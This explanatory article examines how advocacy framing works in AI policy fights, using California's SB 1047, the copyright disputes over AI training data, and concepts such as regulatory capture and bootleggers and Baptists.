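# How Advocacy Framing Is Used in AI Policy Fights

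## What framing is and who uses it in AI policy

Advocacy framing is the practice of presenting a policy question so that one answer looks like the natural one. In disputes over artificial intelligence (AI), companies, campaign groups and officials usually argue for a rule, or for its removal, by appealing to something most listeners already value, such as an open internet, free speech, innovation or safety, rather than to their own interests. Advocates have made these appeals throughout the fights over California's SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act, over whether developers should publish powerful models, and over AI in the 2026 US elections. Some of these advocates were sincere, some had money at stake, and many fit both descriptions.

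The communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing in *Framing* (1993) as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, while leaving others in the background. Frames define a problem, name its cause, make a moral judgment and propose a remedy, though a particular text may do only one or two of these. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news, in which civil wars abroad were the problem, communist rebels the cause, atheistic aggression the judgment, and US support for the other side the remedy.

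Framing can change minds without false statements. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. Participants chose between a programme that would save 200 for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72 percent took the certain option. When the researchers described that same option as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 percent took it. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, since people with strong prior views may disregard it.

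People can frame an issue in good faith. Drawing on 57 interviews with AI professionals, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (*Method, Mind, and Morality*, 2026) found that people use frames to keep up with new information and to decide who is responsible for AI's effects. A frame that a firm or industry deliberately adopts to advance its interests is called a "strategic frame".

### One bill, two frames

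SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It dealt with frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time and which laws often define by the computing power used to train them. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) described the bill as it stood in July, before the August amendments. That version covered only companies that spent more than $100 million, and used a specified high level of computing power, to train a model. It would have required them to test for dangerous capabilities, undergo yearly audits and certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

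Wiener called this "a light touch, basic safety bill". Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm also known as a16z, wrote that it would "stifle open-source AI development" and chill small business. The second description amounts to calling the bill a tax on start-ups, in the loose sense of a cost that large firms can carry and small ones cannot. Set out by Entman's functions, the two frames look like this:

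| | A safety bill | A tax on start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A very capable model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure | New firms and open-source developers face costs and legal risks they cannot bear |
| Cause | Developers may release models without enough testing | Legislators have written vague rules for models instead of rules for harmful uses |
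| Judgment | Whoever builds something this powerful owes the public basic precautions | It is unfair to make small builders pay for speculative dangers |
| Remedy | Require tests, audits and incident reports | Reject the bill and regulate particular uses |

Both columns describe the same text, but the left one leaves out what compliance would cost and the right one leaves out who should be held responsible for a catastrophe.

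### Frame, claim and motive

Arguments over such a bill tend to run together the frame, the factual claims inside it and the motive of the speaker.

A factual claim is one that evidence could support or refute. "This bill will burden start-ups" is a factual claim, and the $100 million threshold is evidence against its plainest version, because most start-ups spend far less than that on training a model. But the bill could still hurt start-ups indirectly. Many build on models that larger developers release for anyone to use, and they would suffer if those developers stopped releasing them for fear of liability. Goldman reported this worry about liability for models that customers had modified. The indirect version is harder to test, but it is still a factual claim, and disliking the start-up frame does not refute it.

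The separation also works in practice. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written feedback on proposed US regulations, used a language model to sort each claim in public comments under one of 12 frames, including safety, economic costs and benefits, and national security. The label records what kind of consideration the commenter raised, not whether the claim is true.

Whether a position is interested or principled is a separate question, about motive. People hold an interested position because the outcome benefits them, whatever the merits, while a principled position is one they would keep even if the same principle went against their interest. Both camps in the SB 1047 fight questioned their opponents' motives. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety supported the bill, said venture capitalists would probably oppose it "irrespective of its content". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up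 incubator Y Combinator, dismissed a list of supporters with links to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, as "EA just doing EA things". Even if both men were right, their claims would not establish whether the audits would have been useful or whether the liability rules would have frightened off open-source developers.

Logicians call the mistake here the circumstantial *ad hominem*: rejecting a view because self-interest explains why someone holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose own studies show that pollution from their factories is within the law. Critics may throw the studies out as self-serving, and yet the studies may be sound. (A disinterested speaker can of course be wrong, too.)

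Motive still has some bearing on trust. Someone who cannot check the factory's measurements has good reason to look for a second set before relying on them. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* goes further and rejects the textbook label of "fallacy" altogether.

 How much weight an interested speaker's word can bear is a question for which economists have built formal models.

### The common appeals

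Either side of a dispute can use any of the four main appeals. An AI developer can defend collecting web pages as training data by appealing to the open internet, where anyone can read and build on what others publish. A website owner can make the same appeal against mass collection if it drives sites behind logins and paywalls. A company can invoke free speech when it objects to publishing information the law requires, and users can invoke it when a company, or a government pressuring one, keeps lawful opinions out of a chatbot's answers.

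People who want lighter rules commonly argue that regulation slows innovation. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recounts that after the US Congress tightened drug approval in 1962, critics complained of a "drug lag" that kept new treatments from patients. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) coded 100 news articles and found the narrative that regulation stifles innovation in 16 percent of them, more than any other narrative they recorded. They were looking for narratives that excuse industry influence, so the figure cannot show whether safety appeals were rarer. Supporters of regulation also use the word "innovation", as in the full title of SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act.

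Safety is the usual argument for testing and oversight. A company that keeps its models private can also cite safety as a reason to stop rivals from publishing theirs, and the rivals can answer that outsiders find more faults in a model they can inspect.

Advocates often add two further appeals to these, competition with China and the protection of children. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the claim that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Advocates can also cite the rivalry with China to justify more control, for example over chip exports. Opponents of SB 1047 warned that the bill would let China take the lead, while Hendrycks presented it as a national security measure. Advocates cite child protection to support age limits and duties on chatbot makers, but the opposing side also appeals to children's interests.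 In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay against slowing AI down, a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen promised every child an infinitely patient AI tutor.

### Who takes part and what they stand to gain

An open-weight model is one with trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, that anyone can download, run and modify. Preemption means that federal law overrides state laws. The table shows the positions that usually serve each group's interests, which may not be what its members believe.

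| Participant | Tends to gain from | Tends to lose from |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-model developers, which sell access but keep the parameters private | Rules that weigh more on smaller or open-weight rivals; one light federal standard in place of many state ones | Liability, audits, limits on training data |
| Open-weight developers | Freedom to publish; wide adoption of their models | Liability for copies they can no longer recall |
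| Chip and cloud companies | More training and use of AI, whoever's model wins | Export controls; limits on computing power |
| Investors | Rising values for the firms they own; easy entry for new ones | Rules that delay or deter start-ups |
| Start-ups | Cheap models to build on; exemptions for small firms | Fixed compliance costs |
| Rights holders, such as authors and publishers | Licence fees for training data | Broad exceptions to copyright |
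| Safety nonprofits and their donors | Laws they have worked for; influence and grants when concern is high | Public indifference; evidence that they overstated the danger |
| Civil liberties groups | Limits on state and corporate power; members and donations | Precedents for controlling speech or watching users |
| Politicians | Votes, donations, credit for acting | Blame for a disaster, or for lost jobs |

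One company can belong in several rows. Google sells cloud computing, designs chips, keeps its leading models closed and publishes smaller open-weight ones, so its interest in a given bill is not always clear. Interests also vary among start-ups. For example, a firm that sells AI audits gains from a law that requires them. Nonprofits' ties to funders and companies matter too. Goldman noted that the Center for AI Safety had funding from Open Philanthropy, a large donor with links to effective altruism, and that Hendrycks also advised Elon Musk's company xAI.

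Some groups with a stake in AI policy are outside the technology industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the established groups whose income AI may threaten. A profession in that position will probably find it more effective to argue in public about the quality of its service than about its fees.

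### Regulatory capture, and Baptists and bootleggers

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated firms shape the rules to benefit themselves at the public's expense. The usual explanation is that a few firms with a lot at stake will outspend and outlast a public whose members each have little at stake. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this explanation to AI and argues that rapid change makes the problem worse because the firms know so much more than the officials.

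Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, which drew on expert interviews, count a policy outcome as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. A good law that companies lobbied for is therefore not capture. In the classic case, established firms welcome strict licensing because it keeps newcomers out. Wei and colleagues also count rules that are too weak, the absence of rules, and poor federal policies that preempt state ones.

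The definition of capture depends on an agreed public interest, but the parties disagree about what that interest is. An investor who thinks the dangers are exaggerated will see capture in a licensing law, while a safety campaigner will see it in the lack of one. "Capture" can therefore be a frame itself, with big companies as the cause and resistance to their preferred policy as the remedy. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some corporate figures, including Andreessen, who make the charge when it seems to serve them, but the charge may be right whatever their motives. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues against a central AI regulator, yet it observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers.

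The economist Bruce Yandle supplied the other concept that people use in these fights. As a government economist in the 1970s, Yandle expected businesses to welcome the removal of costly regulations, but found that some feared it. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut down the competition. The two groups need not meet or approve of each other, and the law passes more easily because both want it. Yandle later described the theory as "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. It explains where support for a rule comes from, but not whether the Baptists are right about alcohol.

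In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen applied Yandle's idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI safety advocates. He described the Baptists as people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would profit from a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from start-ups and open-source competition. A month later Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that "big companies basically want a government-protected cartel". He also classed people who receive salaries or grants to warn about AI as probable bootleggers. This stretches the concept, because Yandle's bootlegger gains from the rule itself, while a salaried researcher gains mainly from continued concern. Andreessen would also qualify under such a loose test, since Andreessen Horowitz backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME. He did concede in the essay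 that attacking people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on their merits.

The label appeared again on a16z's website in *The Precautionary Empire*, where McCune (2025) applied it to advocacy groups and wrote that their backers often have a stake in slowing competitors, but did not name any such backer. Yandle's pairing can also form among a rule's opponents. Critics of SB 1047 included venture capitalists and Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-source company Hugging Face. Jernite shared the bill's aim of making developers more accountable but worried about its effect on models trained by public bodies, charities and groups of researchers.

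## The open internet appeal in the fight over training data

Like the opposition to SB 1047, the defence of AI training on copyrighted work has brought together people with and without money at stake. Developers train models on text, images and music from the web, usually without asking the owners. Libraries, digital rights groups and investors have joined developers in defending the practice, often by appealing to the open internet. Advocates were making that appeal long before generative AI, and at first they did not direct it against copyright.

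### Three earlier episodes

President Bill Clinton's *Message to Internet Users on Electronic Commerce* (1997) released a framework for US policy on online business, in which the White House argued that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid new regulations, taxes and tariffs. But it counted copyright protection among the few jobs government should keep, because sellers "must know that their intellectual property will not be stolen". It also accepted that countries could carry exceptions such as fair use into the digital world. Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, depending mainly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Both sides of the AI dispute can therefore quote this framework, the founding document of light-touch internet policy, in their support.

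By January 2012 campaigners were presenting copyright enforcement as a threat to the open internet. The Congressional Research Service's *Online Copyright Infringement and Counterfeiting* describes the two bills they opposed, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA). Under PIPA, the attorney general could have obtained a court order against a foreign site that enabled infringement and served it on US search engines, advertisers, payment companies and operators of domain name servers. Those companies would have had to block the site or stop dealing with it. SOPA was broader and would also have raised criminal penalties for streaming. Supporters said the bills would protect economic growth and keep counterfeit medicines from patients. Maria Pallante, then head of the US Copyright Office, backed SOPA before Congress (*Statement of Maria A. Pallante*, 2011).

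Opponents called the bills censorship. On 18 January, Wikipedia blacked out its pages for 24 hours and warned that Congress "could fatally damage the free and open internet", as quoted by the Pew Research Center. Google agreed that lawmakers were right to go after pirates but called these bills the wrong way to do it. Intellectual Property Watch (2012) reported the protesters' own count of more than 115,000 participating websites and 10 million petition signatures. The campaign's own record, SOPA Strike's *SOPA Timeline*, lists at least 13 senators who backed away from PIPA in one day. By 20 January, the leaders of both chambers had postponed the bills. Google had a commercial reason to object, since it would have had to carry out the blocking, but the bills did contain the blocking powers.

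In 2017, both sides of the fight over net neutrality claimed to be defending the open internet. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was repealing the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster speeds. Supporters said the rules kept the internet open, while the FCC called its repeal "Restoring Internet Freedom". The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported the state's finding that nearly 18 million were fake.

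Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million generating more than 8.5 million of the fake comments. Internal documents showed that the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Their contractors copied names and addresses they already held, and one used data from a breach. The attorney general, Letitia James, found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, though she criticised the organisers for ignoring red flags and hiding the industry's role. Three contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments in favour of net neutrality, and investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million. Fake comments supporting the rules therefore slightly outnumbered those the industry had paid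 for, and the raw totals were almost useless as a measure of public opinion.

### "Freedom to learn"

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. It received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025), and training on copyrighted work was among the main issues. OpenAI (2025) put its copyright proposals under the heading "Promoting the Freedom to Learn". It asked the government to secure "Americans' freedom to learn from AI" by preserving "American AI models' ability to learn from copyrighted material".

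In the first phrase, the learner is a person using a chatbot, which nobody was proposing to forbid. In the second, it is a commercial product. The phrases draw on a serious legal argument that copyright protects an author's expression but leaves facts and ideas free for anyone to use. OpenAI said that its models extract patterns and insights from works and do not replicate the works for the public. But a person can read a newspaper without copying it, while a developer has to copy the articles to train on them. The word "learn" makes this copying easy to miss, though it is what the courts must judge.

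OpenAI then linked this freedom to competition with China, an argument it also used against state AI laws. It said that Chinese developers will use copyrighted data regardless of the law, and that if American companies cannot, "the race for AI is effectively over". The first claim is plausible, but the second depends on how much useful data American developers would lose and what it would cost them to license the rest. OpenAI gave no estimate of either in its copyright proposals. The U.S. Department of Justice supported OpenAI's position in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), but took no view on whether licensing was feasible or would threaten the industry's existence. It argued only that licensing would hamper innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage.

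OpenAI was also more protective of its own property. In the same submission, it accused the Chinese Communist Party of treating violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw" and asked for protection against the theft of model weights. Weights are secret and newspaper articles are published, so this does not flatly contradict OpenAI's position on training data. A closer comparison is OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models.

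Google asked for much the same thing in plainer terms, defending "balanced copyright rules", including fair use and exceptions for text and data mining (the computer analysis of large collections), as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption*.

Rights holders responded by appealing to fairness. More than 400 actors, musicians and film-makers signed an open letter that March. The letter argued that American leadership in AI must not come at the expense of the creative industries, and pointed to the jobs they support. In a later brief against AI developers in a California case, the Association of American Publishers (2026) and two other trade groups called for "authorization, compensation, and attribution". The word "creators" can obscure the difference between publishers and writers, who can disagree about who should receive the fees. Not all writers want a rule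 requiring permission. Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit for authors who want to share their work broadly, filed in support of the fair use argument.

### The British opt-out

In December 2024 the UK government proposed to let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless its owner had opted out. OpenAI told US officials that the plan would raise "the same regulatory barriers" as the EU's opt-out system, since owners could withdraw their work unpredictably. Rights holders thought the opt-out was too weak, because an author would have to find and mark copies across the web, including on other people's sites, and could not remove a book from a trained model.

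The campaign against the plan looked much like the 2012 blackout with the sides reversed. In February 2025 British newspapers carried the slogan "Make It Fair" on their covers, defending their own income as Google had done on its home page. The same month, more than 1,000 musicians released an album of near-silence, using its combined track titles to accuse the government of legalising music theft. In the House of Lords, the film director Beeban Kidron led several votes for a duty on developers to disclose what they had trained on. The government resisted, and the Data (Use and Access) Act passed in June 2025 without that duty, though it required ministers to report back on the subject.

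About 11,500 people and organisations answered the consultation, and only around 3 percent of those who used its online survey chose the government's preferred option. Respondents chose whether to take part, and the creative industries had urged supporters to respond, so the figure is better evidence of how well one side had organised than of public opinion. The result still influenced the government, which said in its March 2026 report that it no longer had a preferred option. This left commercial developers without the broad exception they had wanted.

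### Where US law stands in late 2026

American courts have ruled partly for each side. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, another judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta, largely because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their market.

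Rights holders won the first appeal. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service, to build a rival research tool. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the court found 2,243 headnotes original enough for protection and rejected the fair use defence. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, presented the ruling as a warning to generative AI defendants in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The judges were more careful and stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross's tool also competed directly with the source it had copied, which is easier to show for a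 legal database than for a chatbot.

Parts of the federal government disagree about whether AI training is fair use. In May 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that some training may be fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The Office was open to the theory of market dilution, which holds that AI output can harm authors by flooding the market with competing work, even if it copies no one in particular. In a September 2026 filing, the Department of Justice told the New York court that training on text is highly transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose, and that courts should judge it under copyright law separately from anything the model later produces. The department warned that licence fees would leave training to the largest technology companies. It also framed the fees politically, saying they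 would work as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies".

OpenAI suggested in its March 2025 submission that the government weigh in on litigation. That October, the Chamber of Progress, an advocacy group with Big Tech backing, asked President Trump to have the Justice Department oppose large class actions and heavy damages in AI copyright cases (Bloomberg Law, *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits*, 2025). The sequence suggests influence but does not prove it, since the administration already favoured the industry's view.

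In early November, the court had still not ruled in the New York case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Times argues that the California decisions do not apply because the authors in those cases had not shown that AI output competed with their work, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

### What the older defenders of fair use add

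On 30 October 2026, OpenAI published extracts from 20 briefs supporting its position, under the title "Fair use benefits everyone". *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) lists the American Library Association, the American Council of the Blind, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the investment firm Khosla Ventures and several trade groups among the signatories. This mixture fits the pattern Yandle described, since Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, while librarians have wanted more freedom to copy for decades.

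EFF, a digital rights nonprofit that helped win the 1990s ruling that source code is speech, argues that copyright gives "the most powerful companies even more control" and that nobody should need permission to learn from existing work. The Internet Archive, which preserves web pages and digitises books, and Creative Commons, which writes licences for sharing work freely, have also long favoured broad fair use. Creative Commons argued in 2023 that training should generally qualify as fair use, although it has since been developing a way for data owners to signal how they want AI developers to use their data. The legal scholar Matthew Sag has defended the underlying theory since 2009, before there was a chatbot industry that could benefit from it.

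The early dates are decent evidence that these people did not invent the principle for AI companies, and so is their support for Ross. In September 2025, EFF, the Internet Archive and several library groups filed a brief supporting Ross (Library Copyright Alliance, *Thomson Reuters and West v. Ross Amicus Brief*, 2025). Ross had closed in 2021 and could not reward anyone. But a win for Ross would have helped every AI developer, so we cannot fully tell from the brief whether the groups acted on principle or as allies of the AI companies.

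Critics point to the funding of groups that make this appeal. EFF received $1 million from a 2011 privacy settlement with Google, although the money came through a court-approved fund and was not a gift. EFF also filed a joint brief with the Chamber of Progress, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026). The backers of some newer groups are harder to identify. AI Progress (2025), a coalition devoted to AI and existing copyright law, is a type of nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, and its submission to the government appears under the name of Avoq, a lobbying and communications firm. The Internet Archive has its own interest, unrelated to AI funding. It lost a case in 2024 over lending scanned books, and a broader fair use doctrine would have helped it.

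The same scrutiny turns up problems among the plaintiffs. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that opposing lawyers cited a study without disclosing that they had funded it, and withdrew it after the court granted OpenAI's motion. And if EFF's long record counts in its favor, so should that of Pallante, who backed SOPA as a public official before going on to lead the publishers' association.

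A group's willingness to disagree with an ally is more telling than its age. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file in the New York case in support of neither party. It agreed that training was probably fair use, but argued that ChatGPT's fetching of web pages to reproduce in its answers probably was not. OpenAI left Wikimedia out of its list. Wikimedia has its own stake, since it loses visitors to chatbots and sells companies high-volume access to its content, but it did not simply adopt either side's position.

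EFF's record suggests that it probably believes what it argues. That record provides very little evidence about OpenAI's motives, because a company can adopt a sincere ally's principle as soon as doing so becomes useful.

### How far the analogy with 2012 goes

In 2012 the open internet appeal described something users could lose directly. A rule on training would reach them by a longer route.

| | SOPA and PIPA | A rule requiring permission for training |
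|---|---|---|
| What the law would restrict | Access to whole websites | Copying inside a developer's systems |
| Who would have to comply | Search engines, advertisers, payment companies, domain name servers | Model developers, possibly including start-ups and researchers |
| Likely effect on the public | Some lawful pages vanish with the pirated ones | No page vanishes, but AI services may cost more or work less well |
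| Main winners with the rule | Film, music, software and drug companies | Publishers with large archives; perhaps developers rich enough to pay |
| Main winners without it | Search and hosting companies, users, pirate sites | AI developers, their investors and their customers |

The comparison to the open internet is strongest against a very broad rule. Search engines copy pages to index them, and in 2015 a US appeals court allowed Google to scan whole books so that people could search them. If courts treated all such copying as infringement, whatever its purpose, archives and scholars would suffer along with OpenAI. A rule that required only commercial developers to pay for training would avoid most of that harm. Defenders of fair use reply that small developers and independent researchers would still struggle to pay, which is a real problem but quite different from censorship.

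The open internet appeal also fails in one important respect. The protesters of 2012 could assume that people would keep publishing online whether or not the bills passed. But if a chatbot answers readers' questions with material from a news site and those readers stop visiting, the site loses the income that paid for its open pages, and its owner may put up a paywall. OpenAI has cited studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers do not replace the Times' journalism, which the Times disputes. Whether chatbots replace the sites they draw on matters more to the future of the open web than whether a model can be said to "learn".

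The largest developers have mixed interests in a licensing requirement. They could probably afford licences that would keep smaller rivals out, which is the bootlegger's usual reason for wanting a rule, but OpenAI opposes the requirement. Its potential liability for past conduct may explain why. The news plaintiffs assert rights in 10.8 million works, and at the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 each, damages would exceed $8 billion if a court found infringement and counted every work separately.

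## California's SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53

OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, even though some critics said the bill would shield large developers like them from competition. The California legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 left out most of the provisions that opponents had attacked, which allows a rough check on their sincerity, because people who really objected to those provisions should have objected less to SB 53.

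### What SB 1047 would have required

The state Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 32–1 in May 2024. Wiener amended the bill in August after industry criticism. The Assembly then passed it 48–16, and the Senate approved the final text 30–9.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on extra data), if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

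The bill dealt with "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included damage on that scale by an AI model acting with little human supervision. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

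SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, and a redacted copy had to be published. Before release, the developer would have had to run the tests and record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill would have prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general.

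Most of these duties were based on reasonable care, a standard that courts already use in negligence cases and that does not require certainty. A court could have considered how a developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

Under the final text of SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop any violation, even before a disaster. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for later violations. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, incorrectly wrote that after the August amendments the attorney general could sue only after a disaster.

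Finally, the bill protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who told the state about dangers, and it covered reports about smaller models too. Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about these protections in their long letters to lawmakers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

### How the main claims compare with the text

People who argued about SB 1047 often had different drafts in mind. The table compares the main claims with the bill as it stood in early summer and as it passed.

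| Claim | Before the August amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| It would burden start-ups | Wrong for nearly all of them directly; indirect harm possible | Same, with a new $10 million floor for fine-tuning |
| It would deter open-source releases | Well founded on liability, less so on shutdown | Weaker, but still a real concern |
| Developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse | False; only lying to the state risked prosecution | False; no perjury provision left |
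| AI companies would leave California | Moving would not have avoided the rules | Same |
| It would prevent catastrophes | It required precautions, with no proof they would be enough | Same, with a slightly softer standard |
| It was "light-touch" | Fair for most of the industry, doubtful for covered developers | Same; no new enforcement division, but earlier audits |

More than 130 founders signed a letter, circulated by Y Combinator, warning that SB 1047's "vague language" could "kill California tech". Few start-ups could have reached the bill's thresholds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to reach them.

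The worry about indirect harm to start-ups depended on the open-source objection, which was better founded. Part of that objection came from the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which complained that requiring developers to build a shutdown capability into their models would make the models hard to publish. In June, the committee responded by excluding copies outside the developer's control, and the final text applied only to models that the developer controlled. After that, it was wrong to describe the requirement as a kill switch for open models.

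Liability for modified copies was harder to fix. Before releasing a model, a developer had to consider whether other people's changes to it, such as removing its safeguards, would create an unreasonable risk. The committee backed the bill but doubted that developers could do this. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and estimated that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000, about one 65-millionth as many, could begin to change a model's behaviour. Yet the June draft left the original developer responsible for a modified copy until someone had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing power required for a covered model.

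The August amendments required developers to take reasonable care, rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, and required that the model "materially" enable a harm. But the final definition of a modified copy was badly drafted. It listed copies fine-tuned for more than $10 million with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, and did not make clear how the bill treated copies fine-tuned for less money. Open-source developers were worried about those cheap modifications, so the complaint about vague language was fair on this point.

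Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the data company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, and Chinese developers took the lead in open-weight models during 2025 anyway, though the law might have made this happen sooner.

Y Combinator's letter falsely warned that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Until August, the bill would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so someone who knowingly lied to the state could have faced criminal charges, but an honest failure to foresee misuse is not perjury. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the August amendments removed the perjury provision. The amendments also dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, an office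 that would have overseen developers, but moved the first mandatory audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

Google told lawmakers that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The bill would have applied to companies doing business in the state wherever they were based, so a developer could have avoided it only by giving up Californian customers. Wiener pointed out that companies had also threatened to leave over California's 2018 privacy law but had stayed. This is a reasonable precedent, although a privacy law does not stop anyone from releasing a product. The weaker claim that founders might start their next company elsewhere is harder to rule out.

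Supporters overreached too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher turned whistleblower, said the bill would have prevented, or led someone to report, a 2022 incident in which Microsoft deployed an early OpenAI model in India without approval. The committee estimated that even the leading models of 2024 were far too small to be covered, so the bill's testing rules probably would not have applied to that model. Its whistleblower rules bound only developers of covered models and their contractors, so they probably would not have bound OpenAI at the time.

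The larger claim, that the bill would help prevent a catastrophe, is plausible but unproven. Testing might reveal a dangerous ability before release, but it might also miss one, and the bill did nothing about dangerous models below its thresholds. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called the measure "light touch" and presented it as common sense. Large developers had indeed already promised governments that they would test their models, but breaking a promise to the White House carried no fine, and none of the promises let a state court halt a release.

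Both sides framed much of this argument around innovation. Meta wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Wiener said that innovation and safety could go hand in hand. In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, argued that the industry had recast regulation as a barrier to innovation. The criticism fits the SB 1047 debate, in which opponents rarely specified which innovations the state would lose or who would have benefited from them. AI Now has its own advocacy agenda, however, and its criticism does not show that any particular rule would impose little burden. The open-source problem was real regardless of the rhetoric about innovation.

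### What the companies and investors had at stake

Meta had the clearest commercial reason to worry about modified copies. Users had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times, and it could not recall them. But Meta argued its case in terms of other people's interests. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024), its deputy privacy chief, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill would endanger models "relied on by startups and small businesses" and make AI "less safe". Sherman also complained that the bill relied on standards that did not exist. He was partly right, because the bill told developers to consider federal guidance and industry best practice, much of which was still being written. Meta's argument served its commercial interest, but the committee's own doubts show that the argument was not just a cover.

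Google was in a similar position but was less exposed because it kept its best models private. OpenAI did too, so it had less to fear from the provisions on modified copies. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, argued instead that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that Congress should handle the national security risks of frontier AI. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions.

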